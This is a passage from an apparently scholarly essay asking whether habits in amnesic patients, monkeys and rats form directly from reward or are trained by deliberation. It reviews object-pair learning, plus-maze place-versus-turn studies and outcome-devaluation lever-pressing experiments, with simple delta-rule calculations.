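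The results from E.P. and G.P. suggest that conclusion was premature. In each six-day experiment, H.M. saw each pair 36 times, roughly a quarter of the practice that E.P. and G.P. had before they first reached 95%. Even if he had been learning at E.P.'s pace, the improvement might have been too small to notice. Suppose E.P. went from about 50% to about 90% over 150 presentations. At a steady rate of progress, the 30 additional times H.M. saw each pair between the first day and the sixth would raise his score by 8 points. A delta-rule learner improves faster at the beginning. If it starts with values of 0.5 and has α = 0.008 and β = 5, it also reaches about 90% after 150 presentations, but it gains about 13 points over H.M.'s six days.

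Each day's score came from only 60 trials, so guessing alone would typically make two days differ by about 9 points. The four series in the table improved by just under 7 points on average, which is compatible with learning at E.P.'s pace and also with learning nothing. Hood and colleagues do mention an 11-day pilot study in which H.M. learned nothing, which suggests that he was slower than E.P. They don't report the scores because the pilot didn't control for his existing preferences.

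Controlling for those preferences may have caused a different problem. Before each experiment, they let H.M. choose an object from each pair, then made the other object correct throughout. If he had kept a weak habit of choosing the toy boat from an earlier experiment, he would have tended to choose it in the pretest, and the dime would have gone under the other object, the sponge. Adding up his practice across the three experiments therefore makes little sense, because some of it may have worked against him. The pretest may also explain why three of the four series started below 50%, since any lasting preference would have led to errors.

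By the third day of the last experiment, H.M. was choosing the object he considered most useful. The experimenters encouraged him to follow his gut feeling instead, but he mostly kept using this strategy. Hood and colleagues doubted that a conscious strategy like this had hidden a habit he had formed, because he did no better in the blocks for which he reported no strategy, and because P.N. also failed without any consistent strategy.

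The instructions may have encouraged these theories. Bayley's team told their patients at every session that one object in each pair was always correct. H.M. was told only that there was a dime under one of the objects and that he should win as many as he could. In the first experiment, he most often said that he was switching sides each time, which is reasonable if the dime might be under either object but pointless if it is always under the same one. His practice also took place within a week, while E.P.'s was spread over months. Since the two studies differed in the amount of practice, its spacing and the instructions, we can't tell which of these mattered most.

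H.M. did retain something about the objects. After the last experiment, the researchers showed him each object next to a close variant, such as a red toothbrush next to a green one, and asked which he had seen before. He was right 65% of the time an hour after training and 90% by the end of the next day's tests. Recognizing the objects didn't help him find the dimes, because he had seen both objects in each pair equally often. P.N. scored 50% on the same test.

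### Monkeys that learn pairs after brain damage

Researchers expected amnesic patients to learn object pairs because monkeys with similar damage had done so. In 1984 Barbara Malamut, Richard Saunders and Mortimer Mishkin reported that monkeys that had lost both the amygdala and the hippocampus learned 20 object pairs as fast as healthy monkeys. The monkeys saw each pair once a day, with food under one of the two objects. Hood and colleagues note that monkeys on this schedule reached 90% correct in fewer than 300 trials, which is fewer than 15 encounters with each pair.

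Murray (2024), in *Quality Controls*, explains that surgeons could then reach the amygdala and hippocampus only by removing the cortex beneath them. The monkeys had therefore lost more tissue than the names of the operations suggest, which makes their normal learning more impressive. After the same kind of surgery, monkeys had great trouble recognising an object they had seen two minutes earlier, and for years researchers treated this as a model of H.M.'s amnesia. Murray and her colleagues later found that damage to the surrounding cortex had caused the whole problem, and that monkeys performed normally on the test when only the amygdala and hippocampus were damaged. Murray now thinks that the test didn't measure the kinds of memory H.M. had lost. We therefore can't assume that Malamut's monkeys had an amnesia like his.

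The patients saw each pair several times a day. On this version of the task, monkeys with medial temporal damage often did worse than healthy ones. Hood and colleagues cite three studies in which healthy monkeys took an average of 330, 456 and 530 trials to reach 97.5%, while monkeys with lesions took 902, 1,426 and 1,100. E.P. first reached 95% after about 1,200 trials and G.P. after about 1,040, so both were within the range of the monkeys with lesions. H.M. never had more than 420 trials in one experiment. Hood and colleagues had considered whether amnesic people would match these monkeys if they had as much practice, but were sceptical because an earlier study had trained patients for 20 days and found no significant learning. That training was far shorter than the 14 or 18 weeks that E.P. and G.P. were trained.

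The match between patients and monkeys may be partly a coincidence. In 1998 Elizabeth Buffalo and colleagues re-examined the monkeys' slow learning. They attributed it to accidental damage to area TE, a high-level visual region near the medial temporal lobe, rather than to the loss of the hippocampus.

Teng and colleagues (2000), in *Contrasting effects on discrimination learning after hippocampal lesions and conjoint hippocampal-caudate lesions*, support this explanation. They tested 18 monkeys with damage to the hippocampal region. Eleven learned eight pairs normally. The other seven, which also had damage to the tail of the caudate nucleus, part of the striatum, had trouble. With a single, easy pair of objects, all the groups with lesions learned poorly, whether or not the caudate was intact. Teng and colleagues infer that the hippocampus helps with easy discriminations, which an animal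 can learn quickly, and that an animal needs the caudate to learn harder ones normally, which takes many trials.

None of those seven monkeys had damage to only the caudate, so their results can't show whether caudate damage alone would have been enough. Clark and Squire cite a later study in which monkeys with damage only to the caudate were severely impaired at learning object pairs. The tail in particular is hard to isolate. *The visual corticostriatal loop through the tail of the caudate* points out that no animal study had lesioned only the tail, and that nobody had reported a person with damage only there.

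Clark and Squire conclude that monkeys learn the pairs gradually, through the striatum, whereas healthy people memorise which objects are correct. The better people can describe the objects, the better they do. On this view, E.P. and G.P. learned as monkeys do because they had no alternative. But the two men needed at least twice as many trials as healthy monkeys usually take. If people have the same habit system as monkeys and it was intact in these men, something else must have slowed them down. Possible causes include conscious guesses that interfered with their learning and damage outside the medial temporal lobe.

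### Gaffan's alternative to habits

David Gaffan, who studied memory in monkeys, doubted that learning object pairs involved habits, which Mishkin had defined as automatic connections between a stimulus and a response. According to Hood and colleagues, Gaffan proposed that monkeys instead learn to associate an object with a reward. An animal that has learned this way knows that the key goes with food, and reaches for the key because it wants the food.

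Gaffan had to explain why monkeys that do badly on recognition tests can still learn object pairs. He argued that the two tasks make different demands on the ability to identify objects, so the results can be explained without two memory systems. He also had to explain why damage to the striatum impairs the learning of pairs. He suggested that visual memories of reward influence behaviour through a pathway from the cortex to the striatum. If so, the striatum would be part of the route from memory to action, and damage to it would impair performance even if the animal had no habits.

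Later recordings are compatible with his view. *Brain substrates for automatic retrieval of value memory*, a 2021 review, describes experiments in which monkeys looked at objects that had earlier come with large or small rewards. The rear part of the striatum, which includes the tail of the caudate, signalled each object's value although the task required no choice. The region that Teng and colleagues found necessary may therefore store or retrieve the values of objects without linking them to particular movements. The patients' fairly good scores with new pairings fit this idea, although their failure at sorting fits it less well.

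The difference between the two accounts matters because an animal that knows which food is under each object can choose according to its current appetite. *The drive to strive* describes a test of this using outcome devaluation, which makes a reward unwanted. Monkeys learn 60 pairs at once, with one kind of food under half of the correct objects and another kind under the rest. They then choose between two correct objects that have different foods under them. A monkey that has just eaten its fill of one food should prefer the objects that go with the other.

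*Ventrolateral prefrontal cortex is required for performance of a strategy implementation task* reports that healthy monkeys do change their choices in this way. Monkeys with damage to the orbital prefrontal cortex, just above the eyes, learned the pairs in a similar number of sessions but changed their choices less when a food lost its value. So a monkey can learn which objects to choose without being able to make full use of what it knows about the food. Knowing that an animal has learned object pairs is therefore not enough to tell whether it has a habit in the conditioning sense.

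Bayley's team didn't run a devaluation test with E.P. and G.P. The patients' failure at sorting shows that they couldn't use their knowledge in a new format, but not that they would have kept choosing the same objects once they were no longer worth choosing. The experimenters could have tested this by announcing, for example, that every object marked "correct" would now lose the patient a dollar. Patients acting from habit alone would have kept choosing those objects. Without such a test, it remains unclear whether the patients had a habit in that sense.

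Gaffan's account does less to weaken the claim that the patients learned without a deliberative teacher. Whether feedback gave the key a high value or strengthened a tendency to reach for it, no deliberative process had to work out that the key was the right choice. The softmax formula also compares two stored values, and it doesn't require predicting what will happen next. The account would weaken the claim more if the patients had consciously recalled earlier results and reasoned from them, but they couldn't recall any.

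Gaffan also proposed a reason why people with amnesia find the task harder than monkeys do. People have seen combs and keys all their lives, so they have to remember what a comb meant in this experiment as opposed to everywhere else, and memory for context depends on the medial temporal lobe. A laboratory monkey has presumably never seen a comb, so it doesn't have this problem. Hood and colleagues support this idea with a study in which monkeys with hippocampal damage had trouble distinguishing objects in different contexts. If Gaffan is right, patients like E.P. should learn faster with objects unlike any they had seen.

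### Reasoning within a session

The most serious objection to using E.P. and G.P. as a counterexample is that they may have trained their habits by reasoning that they later forgot. They knew from the instructions that one object in each pair was always correct, so a patient who turned over the comb and read "incorrect" could infer that the key was correct and decide to choose it next time.

The patients' scores in their last training sessions, 85% and 92.5%, are not enough to show that they had carried anything over from earlier weeks. A patient who remembered everything within a session but nothing from one session to the next could get about 90% by reasoning. He would have to guess the first time he saw each of the eight pairs, and would be right about four times. He would then get the remaining 32 trials right, for a total of about 36 out of 40.

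Other results do show it. The imaginary patient would score about 90% in his very first session, whereas E.P. and G.P. started at 45% and 55% and took months to improve. To get a perfect score, he would have to guess right on all eight pairs the first time he saw them, and the odds against that are 255 to 1. Yet E.P. got all 40 trials right when he was given the original task again after failing at sorting for the second time, and G.P. scored 100% in the test without instructions. The patients must have known most of the answers, in some sense, before these sessions began. As with the two buttons, they couldn't have worked out the answers by thinking about the objects.

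Real patients would also have remembered much less during a session than the imaginary one. On average, a pair reappeared after about seven trials with other objects, which would probably have interrupted any silent rehearsal. Healthy people's working memory is limited too. Chase, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Adolescent and adult mice use both incremental reinforcement learning*, cite studies in which people relied on working memory when they had few stimuli to learn about, and also learned gradually from reward when they had too many to keep in mind.

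Thinking may still have helped in more modest ways. Silently rehearsing "the key is right" might have strengthened the effect of a trial. The instructions could have helped more, because they directed the patients' attention to the objects rather than the sides and gave them less reason to invent theories like H.M.'s. Both men still did very well when the experimenters left out the instructions at the end, so by then they no longer needed them, but they may have needed them to learn the pairs in the first place. Testing this would require training similar patients for months without ever telling them the rule.

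Monkeys come close to providing this test, since nobody can tell them the rule. They might still use the frontal lobes to work something out, but the evidence suggests that they don't need to for this task. *What does the mediodorsal thalamus do?* describes experiments that disconnected monkeys' prefrontal cortex from the part of the cortex that recognises objects. The monkeys still learned many pairs at once, and were severely impaired only when they learned one pair at a time in consecutive trials. In Teng's study, hippocampal damage similarly impaired the learning of a single easy pair but not of eight pairs together. Perhaps both regions help when an animal can keep the last result in mind, and matter less when other objects intervene. But each operation left the other region working, so these experiments don't completely rule out a deliberative teacher.

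### Feedback, repetition and ordinary learners

This task shows more clearly than the motor tasks that the patients learned from feedback. Repetition alone can't explain the result, because E.P. and G.P. at first chose wrong objects about as often as right ones, and repeating those choices would have strengthened both equally. Only the word "correct" on the base distinguished the right objects from the wrong ones.

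Whether that word counts as a reward is less certain. It had no value in itself, and as with the two flowers in the butterfly game, "incorrect" also revealed the right answer. A patient who made this inference on every trial would be learning from a target. But a delta-rule learner doesn't need the inference, because it can lower the value of the object it chose, leave the other object's value unchanged, and still end up preferring the right one. H.M.'s dimes were closer to ordinary rewards, and he learned less from them than E.P. and G.P. learned from a printed word, though he had much less practice.

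The two men's learning is a serious problem for the claim that every cached policy is a distillation of earlier deliberation. A defender's best reply is that choosing between two objects is a very simple policy, and that the case is not evidence about complicated ones.

The case also says little about how healthy adults usually learn. The controls needed at most 15 presentations of each pair, about a tenth of what E.P. needed. In the experiments by Hood and colleagues, healthy people who made a mistake often remarked that they had forgotten which object had won before. They were relying on conscious memory. Someone who can memorise eight pairs in an afternoon or two has little need of a method that takes four months, so E.P. and G.P. learned in a way that people with good memories may seldom use for a task like this. The controls' speed doesn't show that healthy people's habits begin with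 a plan, though, because remembering which object won is not the same as deliberating.

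## Rats running mazes without a working hippocampus

Rats, like monkeys, can't be told the rule of a task, and an experimenter can choose which part of a rat's brain to damage before it has learned anything. Rats are therefore better suited than E.P. and G.P. to showing whether a habit can form without a brain region that would probably help train it. In a maze, that region is most likely the hippocampus. When a rat pauses at a junction and looks down each path, activity in its hippocampus sometimes represents places it hasn't reached yet, as if the rat were working out where each path leads.

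### Two tasks in an eight-armed maze

In 1989 Mark Packard, Richard Hirsh and Norman White gave rats two tasks in a radial maze, which has eight arms leading out from a central platform. In the *win-shift* task, each arm holds food once per session, so the rat should go only to arms it hasn't visited. Nothing in the maze marks those arms. The rat presumably keeps track of them by landmarks in the room (Goodman, 2021, *Place vs. Response Learning*). In the *win-stay* task, lights mark four randomly chosen arms, and the rat can collect food from each twice, so it should approach a lit arm even if it has already eaten there.

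Some of the rats had damage to the caudate nucleus, and others to the fimbria-fornix, a bundle of fibres that connects the hippocampus to deeper parts of the brain. The rats with fornix damage did worse than healthy rats at win-shift but better at win-stay. Those with caudate damage performed normally at win-shift but badly at win-stay. The fornix group may have done better at win-stay because a healthy rat remembers emptying an arm and tends to go elsewhere, which is a mistake when the food comes back.

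Four years later Robert McDonald and White added a third task. They shut rats in two arms in turn, one lit and one unlit, with food in only one. Later they let the rats move between the arms when neither held food. Healthy rats spent more time in the arm where they had eaten. Damage to the amygdala weakened this preference but didn't affect win-shift or win-stay, while damage to the hippocampal system or the dorsal striatum left the preference intact. Rats therefore probably don't solve the win-stay task just because lights become attractive through their association with food, since amygdala damage should then have impaired them.

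A defender of the deliberation view can accept all this. When a light marks the correct arms and they change at random, a map of the room doesn't help, so the hippocampus has nothing to contribute. Approaching a light also isn't always a habit in the conditioning sense. *The response strategy and the place strategy in a plus‐maze* (Kosaki, Pearce and McGregor, 2018) describes a study by Sage and Knowlton in which making the food unwanted slowed rats on the win-stay task early in training but not after long practice. A better test of the deliberation view would use a task that rats can solve with either a map or a habit.

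### Going to a place or repeating a turn

In the 1940s, psychologists argued over whether a rat in a maze learns where the food is or which way to turn. Some of them used a maze shaped like a plus sign. During training, the rat always starts from the south arm and finds food in the west arm, so its behavior doesn't show whether it is heading for the west side of the room or just turning left. The experimenter then starts the rat from the north arm. A rat that has learned the place turns right and reaches the west arm again, while a rat that has learned the turn goes left into the east arm.

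The early results conflicted, largely because the rooms differed. Goodman reports that rats learn places faster when the room has many landmarks and learn turns faster when the surroundings are bare.

Packard and McGaugh (1996), in *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate-Nucleus with Lidocaine*, gave rats four training trials a day for 14 days and tested them from the opposite arm once on day 8 and once on day 16. Three minutes before each test, they injected salt water or lidocaine, an anaesthetic that temporarily silences brain tissue. The injections went into either the upper part of the hippocampus or the upper outer (dorsolateral) part of the caudate nucleus.

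| Injection before the test | Day 8, after 28 training trials | Day 16, after 56 training trials |
|---|---|---|
| Salt water | went to the place | repeated the turn |
| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | no preference | repeated the turn |
| Lidocaine in the caudate | went to the place | went to the place |

Rats with a working hippocampus and caudate switched from going to the place to repeating the turn. By day 16 they could repeat the turn without the hippocampus. When the caudate was inactivated, they went to the place instead, which shows that they still knew it.

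Distillation predicts this order. A rat that always starts from the same arm and goes to the same place makes the same turn every time, so a caudate that copied those turns would gradually acquire the habit. On this *teacher account*, the hippocampus trains the caudate. On the *parallel account*, both regions start learning from the food reward on the first day, but the caudate learns more slowly.

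We can't use the injection results to choose between these accounts, because every rat had a working hippocampus throughout training. The results show which region a rat needs in order to use what it has learned, but not which regions it needed in order to learn it.

A difference in learning speed also can't explain the switch by itself. Suppose each region follows the delta rule, with a value that starts at 0 and rises towards 1 as the rat finds food, and that α is 0.2 for the place and 0.03 for the turn. After 28 rewarded trials, the place has a value of almost 1 and the turn a value of 0.57. After 56, the turn has still reached only 0.82. For the rat to switch to the turn, the turn must have some other advantage once it is strong enough, perhaps that the habit produces a response sooner or takes less effort. The teacher account needs the same addition, since a copy has no inherent advantage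 over the original.

### Learning the turn without a hippocampus

Kosaki and colleagues tested the teacher account more directly by destroying the hippocampus before training. Twelve rats had this operation, and ten controls had surgery that left the brain undamaged. All then learned to find chocolate pellets in one arm of a T-shaped maze. The rats without a hippocampus needed 29 trials on average to meet the researchers' standard, and the controls needed 32, not a reliable difference.

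When the rats started from the opposite side, most of the controls went to where the food had been, while the rats without a hippocampus mostly repeated the turn they had learned. These rats had therefore acquired a turning habit without first having a hippocampal map.

Each rat took this test twice, once after an hour of unlimited chocolate pellets and once after its ordinary food. The rats without a hippocampus repeated the turn both times and ran no more slowly when full of chocolate. The controls still went to the place when full, but took longer to get there. This suggests that the turn was a habit in the conditioning sense, although the difference between the groups' reactions to devaluation narrowly missed statistical significance.

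The controls were mostly learning the place and seem to have learned less about the turn, so the equal learning speeds don't show that both groups acquired the turning habit equally fast. In an earlier experiment, Kosaki and colleagues had trained 24 healthy rats in a room with less noticeable landmarks. When the rats wanted the pellets, 14 went to the place and 10 repeated the turn. When they were full, 6 went to the place and 18 repeated the turn. Some rats had evidently learned both, and repeated the turn when they no longer wanted the food. They could instead have been avoiding the food, but Kosaki and colleagues doubt this because the rats ran about as fast as before.

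The later experiment had more striking landmarks, and its controls kept going to the place even when full, which suggests that they had only a weak turning habit. This is a problem for the teacher account, which predicts that a hippocampus with better information about the room would train a stronger habit. However, the two experiments used different rooms, and the rats in the earlier one had about six more training trials.

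The results from Packard and McGaugh's rats support the same conclusion. After 28 trials with a working hippocampus, they showed no preference for the turn when the anaesthetic silenced that region. Kosaki's rats preferred the turn after about the same amount of training with no hippocampus. If the hippocampus trains the habit, Packard and McGaugh's rats should have had the stronger habit. The two laboratories used different mazes and schedules, and each rat makes only one choice per test, which can easily hide a weak preference. But neither comparison suggests that the hippocampus helped.

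A working hippocampus can even hinder learning in a different version of the plus maze. The rat starts sometimes from the north and sometimes from the south, and the experimenter moves the food so that the same turn is always correct, which often makes it a mistake to return to where the food was last time. According to Goodman, rats with a damaged or silenced hippocampus learn this task at least as well as healthy rats, and in some experiments faster. Damage to the dorsolateral striatum, which includes the part of the caudate that Packard and McGaugh silenced, impairs learning which turn to make but not learning where the food is.

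### When the turn comes first

The turning habit doesn't seem to be a copy of what the hippocampus has worked out, because conditions that speed up place learning can slow down the habit. Goodman cites studies in which rats learned places quickly when trials were 30 seconds apart and slowly when they were 15 to 30 minutes apart, while rats learning a turn did better with the longer gaps. Stress also impairs place learning and helps rats learn turns.

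Rats can also learn to repeat a turn first and go to a place later. Asem and Holland (2013), in *Immediate Response Strategy and Shift to Place Strategy in Submerged T-Maze*, filled a plus maze with cloudy water and hid a platform in one arm, which rats had to reach to escape. After four training trials, eight of the ten rats in one group and eight of the 12 in another repeated the turn when they started from the opposite arm. By the end of training, 21 of 24 rats went to the platform's location instead. When Asem and Holland drained the maze and used food as the reward, they found the usual order. On their first test, 12 of 16 rats went to the food's location, and on their last, 13 of 16 repeated the turn.

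Four trials are too few to show that the turn was a habit. The rats may have just repeated the movement that had last got them out of the water. Asem and Holland suggest that the water provokes automatic movements and stress hormones, and that escape quickly reinforces whichever movement came before it. The rats could also have known the place early on without using that knowledge. Even so, the reversal shows that rats don't have to start by going to a place before they come to repeat a turn. The usual order may not hold for all rats even with food. Goodman cites evidence that only males reliably make the switch, while females' preference depends on their oestrogen levels, though other studies have found no such pattern in females.

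Researchers can also change when the switch happens. In 1999 Packard injected glutamate, a chemical that excites neurons, just after some of the rats' early training sessions. Rats injected in the caudate were already repeating the turn on day 8, while those injected in the hippocampus were still going to the place on day 16. The timing of the switch therefore depends on how strongly each region stores the day's experience. This fits the idea that the two regions learn in parallel, but the early habit could also have occurred if the caudate copies the hippocampus and the glutamate made the copying more efficient.

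Recordings also leave it unclear whether the outer part of the dorsal striatum, on which turning habits depend, learns on its own or is trained by another region. In 2010 Catherine Thorn and colleagues recorded from the inner and outer parts as rats learned a T-maze. Patterns of activity developed in both parts over the same period, though at different rates. Activity in the outer part began changing before the rats had mastered the maze, but it would also change during learning if another region were training it.

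The best evidence for the teacher account is a study by Gardner and colleagues, which Goodman mentions. Rats that had to solve a working-memory problem throughout training did not make the usual switch to the turn. Such a distraction should disrupt a deliberating teacher more than it disrupts learning from reward. But the extra problem may instead have kept the rats relying on the hippocampus, so that they went to the place even though a turning habit had formed. The researchers could check this by silencing the hippocampus in a final test. If the rats then repeated the turn, that would show the habit had formed despite the distraction.

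Well-trained rats can know both the place where food is and the turn that leads to it. *Place versus response learning revisited* describes rats that learned a radial maze in which both the place and the turn led to food. When the researchers rearranged the maze to test each kind of knowledge separately, the rats did well on both tests. But this doesn't show that the two kinds of knowledge formed independently. Gasser, Pereira de Vasconcelos and colleagues (2019) point out that most of the evidence for independence comes from simple, repetitive tasks in which rats can't correct a wrong turn by relying on place instead. The two systems may interact more in tasks that allow such corrections.

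### Other possible teachers

The rats without a working hippocampus are a better counterexample to the universal claim than the amnesic patients, partly because there is better evidence that the rats had cached what they learned. They made a turn that took them away from the food's usual place, and they made it just as readily when they didn't want the food.

A study of mice by De Leonibus and colleagues complicates this. They trained the animals until most of them repeated the turn, then paired the food with nausea. When the mice started from the opposite arm, they became less likely to repeat the turn, which suggests that the turn depended on the food's value. Kosaki and colleagues reply that the mice continued their maze training while the food was being paired with nausea, so several times the turn led them to food that had made them ill. This could have weakened the habit by punishing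 the turn directly.

It is harder to rule out that the rats' deliberate choices trained the habit. The lever-pressing tests mentioned earlier suggest that rats with hippocampal damage can still choose actions by their consequences. A rat could predict that turning left leads to chocolate, and its caudate could learn the habit from the resulting choices. This learning would have had to finish quickly, because when the rats were tested after about 29 trials, their turns did not depend on the value of the chocolate.

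If another brain region trains the turning habit when the hippocampus isn't working, the dorsomedial striatum (the inner part of the striatum) is a likely candidate, because rats need it to pursue goals with a lever. But in an experiment Goodman cites, rats whose dorsomedial striatum was damaged before training were more likely to repeat the turn. The habit can therefore form when either region isn't working, but these experiments don't show that it can form when neither works, because each group of rats had lost only one.

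Food must have contributed to the learning. Kosaki and colleagues rewarded half of the rats for turning left and the other half for turning right, and repetition alone would have strengthened whichever turn a rat happened to prefer at the start. Once a rat was choosing correctly on most trials, however, repetition alone could have produced any further learning. None of these maze experiments varied the reward while keeping the number of turns constant.

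The rats are also better evidence about ordinary learning than E.P. and G.P. are. Unlike the two men, the rats without a hippocampus learned as quickly as the controls. Healthy rats also come to repeat the turn if they practise long enough, and on day 16 they needed the dorsolateral caudate to do it. The damage seems to have revealed a process that also occurs in healthy rats, but that the hippocampus can mask for the first week or so of training. Like the object-pair results, though, these results are not evidence about complex skills.

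## Rats that press levers without the brain circuits for pursuing goals

In the 1890s Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that opened if the cat pulled a loop or pressed a catch. The cats clawed and bit at everything until they happened to make the right movement. Over repeated trials they got out faster, but mostly gradually, and Thorndike took this as evidence that they had not suddenly understood how the box worked. In 1898 he explained the improvement by the law of effect, under which satisfying results strengthen the connection between a situation and a response, and unpleasant results weaken it.

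The law describes direct reinforcement, in which the animal need not learn what its response leads to. A cat trained this way would pull the loop without expecting to get out. Watching the cat can't show whether this is true, because a cat that expected to get out would also pull the loop.

In the maze experiments too, a rat without a hippocampus may have planned its turns with other parts of its brain, and those plans may have trained the habit. Experiments with levers do more to rule this out, because researchers have a good test of whether a rat is pressing to get the food, and they have found that rats without certain brain regions fail it.

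### Spoiling the food

The test is outcome devaluation. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, illustrate it with an experiment that Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published in 1981. Hungry rats pressed a lever to earn one kind of pellet, either sugar or grain, and got the other kind free, whatever they did. The experimenters then took the lever away and made the rats ill after they ate one kind, until they refused to eat it. Some rats were made ill after eating the kind they had earned, and others after eating the free kind. Finally, the experimenters returned the lever, but pressing it no longer produced anything.

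The experimenters had put some rats off the pellet they used to earn and others off the free one. The first group pressed less. All the rats had been ill and had gone off one food, so a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference. The rats must have known which pellet the lever produced. They also couldn't have learned that pressing led to sickness, because the lever was absent while they were ill, unlike the mice that kept running their maze while the food was making them ill.

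Withholding the pellets during the test may seem odd, but the test wouldn't work otherwise. Suppose a rat has only a cached value for pressing, which it updates by the delta rule with α = 0.1. Every press paid off in training, so the value has reached 1. A good pellet counts as a reward of 1, and a spoiled pellet or no pellet counts as 0. After ten presses in the test, the value would be:

| | Earned pellet spoiled | Earned pellet still good |
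|---|---|---|
| Test with pellets | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Test without pellets | 0.35 | 0.35 |

If the test included pellets, this rat would soon press less for a spoiled pellet than for a good one, even without planning. Without pellets, the value it has learned for pressing falls equally in both cases. A rat that plans can press less from the start, because it combines its knowledge that pressing produces sugar with its new dislike of sugar. A difference between the groups in a test without pellets is therefore a sign of planning, at least in the simple sense of choosing an action for what it leads to.

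### Practice and schedules of reward

In 1982 Adams reported that rats lose this sensitivity with practice. After the experimenters devalued the food, rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less, while rats that had made 500 kept pressing. The deliberation view explains this well, since planning would control the pressing at first and a cached copy of its output would take over later.

The reward schedule matters as well as the amount of practice. Perez and Dickinson recall that several experiments before 1981 had looked for goal-directed pressing in rats and failed to find it. All of them had used an *interval schedule*, in which a reward becomes available only after some time has passed. Adams and Dickinson had used a *ratio schedule*, in which every press has the same chance of producing a reward.

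In 1983, Dickinson and colleagues compared ratio and interval schedules by pairing rats on different schedules, so that one rat's rewards determined the other's. One comparison matched the probability that a press would produce food, and another matched the rate at which food arrived. In both, devaluation reduced pressing in the rats on ratio schedules but not in those on interval schedules. The interval rats had also pressed more slowly during training.

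The rats that pressed more were the ones whose pressing still depended on the food's value, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that habits grow by repetition alone. But the devaluation test shows only whether habit or planning has more control over the pressing. A ratio schedule might strengthen both, and strengthen planning more.

Dickinson suggested in 1985 that rats discover what pressing does by noticing that they get more food when they press more. On a ratio schedule the rate of reward Y is proportional to the rate of pressing B:

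Y = nB

Here n is the chance that a press pays off. For interval schedules, Perez and Dickinson give a commonly used approximation:

Y = B / (tB + a)

In this formula t is the average wait before the next reward becomes available, and a depends on the rat's pattern of pressing. If one press in 20 is rewarded on a ratio schedule, a rat that goes from 10 presses a minute to 20 doubles its reward rate, from 0.5 rewards a minute to 1. On an interval schedule with t = 1 minute and a = 1, the same increase in pressing raises the rate only from 0.91 to 0.95. A rat on an interval schedule therefore has little reason to connect the food with how much it presses.

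Long practice could have the same effect under either schedule. A well-trained rat presses at a steady rate, so it rarely learns what would happen if it pressed more or less. On this explanation, habits take over partly because the rat loses track of the connection between pressing and food, not because a planning system has finished training them.

A choice of actions can also keep behaviour goal-directed. In an experiment by Kosaki and Dickinson, rats trained on interval schedules with two levers, each for a different food, remained sensitive to devaluation, even when only one lever was present in the test. Rats with the same training on a single lever ignored devaluation.

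Long practice does not always produce a shift from goals to habits, either. In *Distinct recruitment of dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum erodes with extended training* (2019), rats on average ignored devaluation both early and late in training, although individual rats varied. The shift is common in rats, but it depends a good deal on how the experimenter arranges the task.

### Damage to the circuit for pursuing goals

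The *prelimbic cortex*, in the middle of a rat's frontal lobes, seems to be necessary for learning which action leads to which outcome. In 2003 Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau injected a toxin into this region in 11 rats before any training. They injected it into the *infralimbic cortex*, just below, in another 11 rats, and operated on ten more without using the toxin. After examining the brains, they excluded five rats whose damage was on one side only or had spread too far.

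Each rat learned to press a lever in each of two boxes that differed in size, colour and layout. It earned about 500 rewards over 20 sessions in one box, and about 50 over five sessions in the other. One lever delivered food pellets and the other delivered sugar solution. Before the test, the rat had free access to one of these rewards for an hour, and for a while no longer wanted it. The rat then spent 15 minutes with each lever, with no rewards given. Two days later it repeated the test after filling up on the other reward.

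| | Presses per minute in last training session, 50-reward lever | Presses per minute in last training session, 500-reward lever | Effect of devaluation, 50-reward lever | Effect of devaluation, 500-reward lever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No damage | 8.9 | 15.0 | pressed less | none |
| Prelimbic damage | 6.9 | 15.3 | none | none |
| Infralimbic damage | 8.7 | 14.1 | pressed less | pressed less |

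The rats with prelimbic damage learned to press about as fast as the healthy rats, and the small differences in their press rates could have been due to chance. But the rats with damage ignored devaluation even on the lever that had delivered only about 50 rewards, a stage at which the healthy rats were still pressing for the food.

The rats with prelimbic damage did notice that they were full. When the researchers offered both rewards after the tests, every group mostly refused the one it had just eaten. All the groups also visited the food tray less often when they were full of the reward that usually arrived there. So the rats with prelimbic damage could use their current appetite to decide whether to approach the tray, but not whether to press the lever.

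Laura Corbit and Bernard Balleine also reported in 2003 that rats with prelimbic lesions learned to press but ignored devaluation. In 2005 Henry Yin and colleagues found the same pattern after damage to the rear part of the dorsomedial striatum, the inner region that the maze experiments had already suggested as a possible planner. They damaged this area before training in some rats and after training in others. Only the first group provides evidence about where habits come from, because the others had a working planner while they learned.

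Damage to the prelimbic cortex makes rats insensitive to devaluation only if it happens before they learn the task, so the region apparently helps to form the knowledge but isn't needed to store or use it. The dorsomedial striatum is needed both to form this knowledge and to use it later.

*The role of the anterior, mediodorsal, and parafascicular thalamus in instrumental conditioning* describes an experiment that interrupted communication between two connected brain regions in rats. The researchers damaged the prelimbic cortex on one side of the brain and the mediodorsal thalamus on the other, and cut the fibres between the two halves. Each region survived on one side, but the two could no longer work together. The rats learned to press the lever at a normal rate, but devaluing the food affected them differently from how it affected the controls. Learning to press therefore seems to need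 less of this circuit than adjusting to a change in the food's value.

Damage to the dorsolateral striatum, the outer region that turning habits depend on, has the opposite effect. Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004), in *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, trained rats to press for sugar on interval schedules, then made them dislike the sugar. Healthy rats kept pressing, but rats with dorsolateral damage pressed less. In a second experiment, rats with damage to the dorsomedial striatum behaved like the healthy ones. That result alone is little evidence about the dorsomedial region, because even healthy rats kept pressing for sugar they disliked, so the damage could not have made them any less sensitive to its value.

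Rats with infralimbic lesions also remained sensitive to devaluation after long training. Killcross and Coutureau thought the infralimbic cortex was more likely to help habits override the pursuit of a goal than to store habits. If so, healthy rats may still know what pressing the lever produces long after they stop using that knowledge, which counts against the idea that they lose it through practice.

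Rats can therefore learn to press a lever with either system damaged. If the outer striatum only copied decisions from the goal-directed system, it should have had little to copy after that system was damaged. Without a teacher, the update rule for distillation has no target p\*, so the preferences don't change. The delta rule needs only an action and a reward, and these rats had both.

Rats with prelimbic damage provide more direct evidence than amnesic patients, who can still reason. The rats failed a test of the ability that is supposed to do the training.

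### What the rats might still have planned

A rat that fails one test of planning may still have some plans. The visits to the food tray show that the rats still knew something about the food. A rat could use such knowledge to head towards a place without knowing what the lever does, and it would need a further step to turn that knowledge into a reason for pressing.

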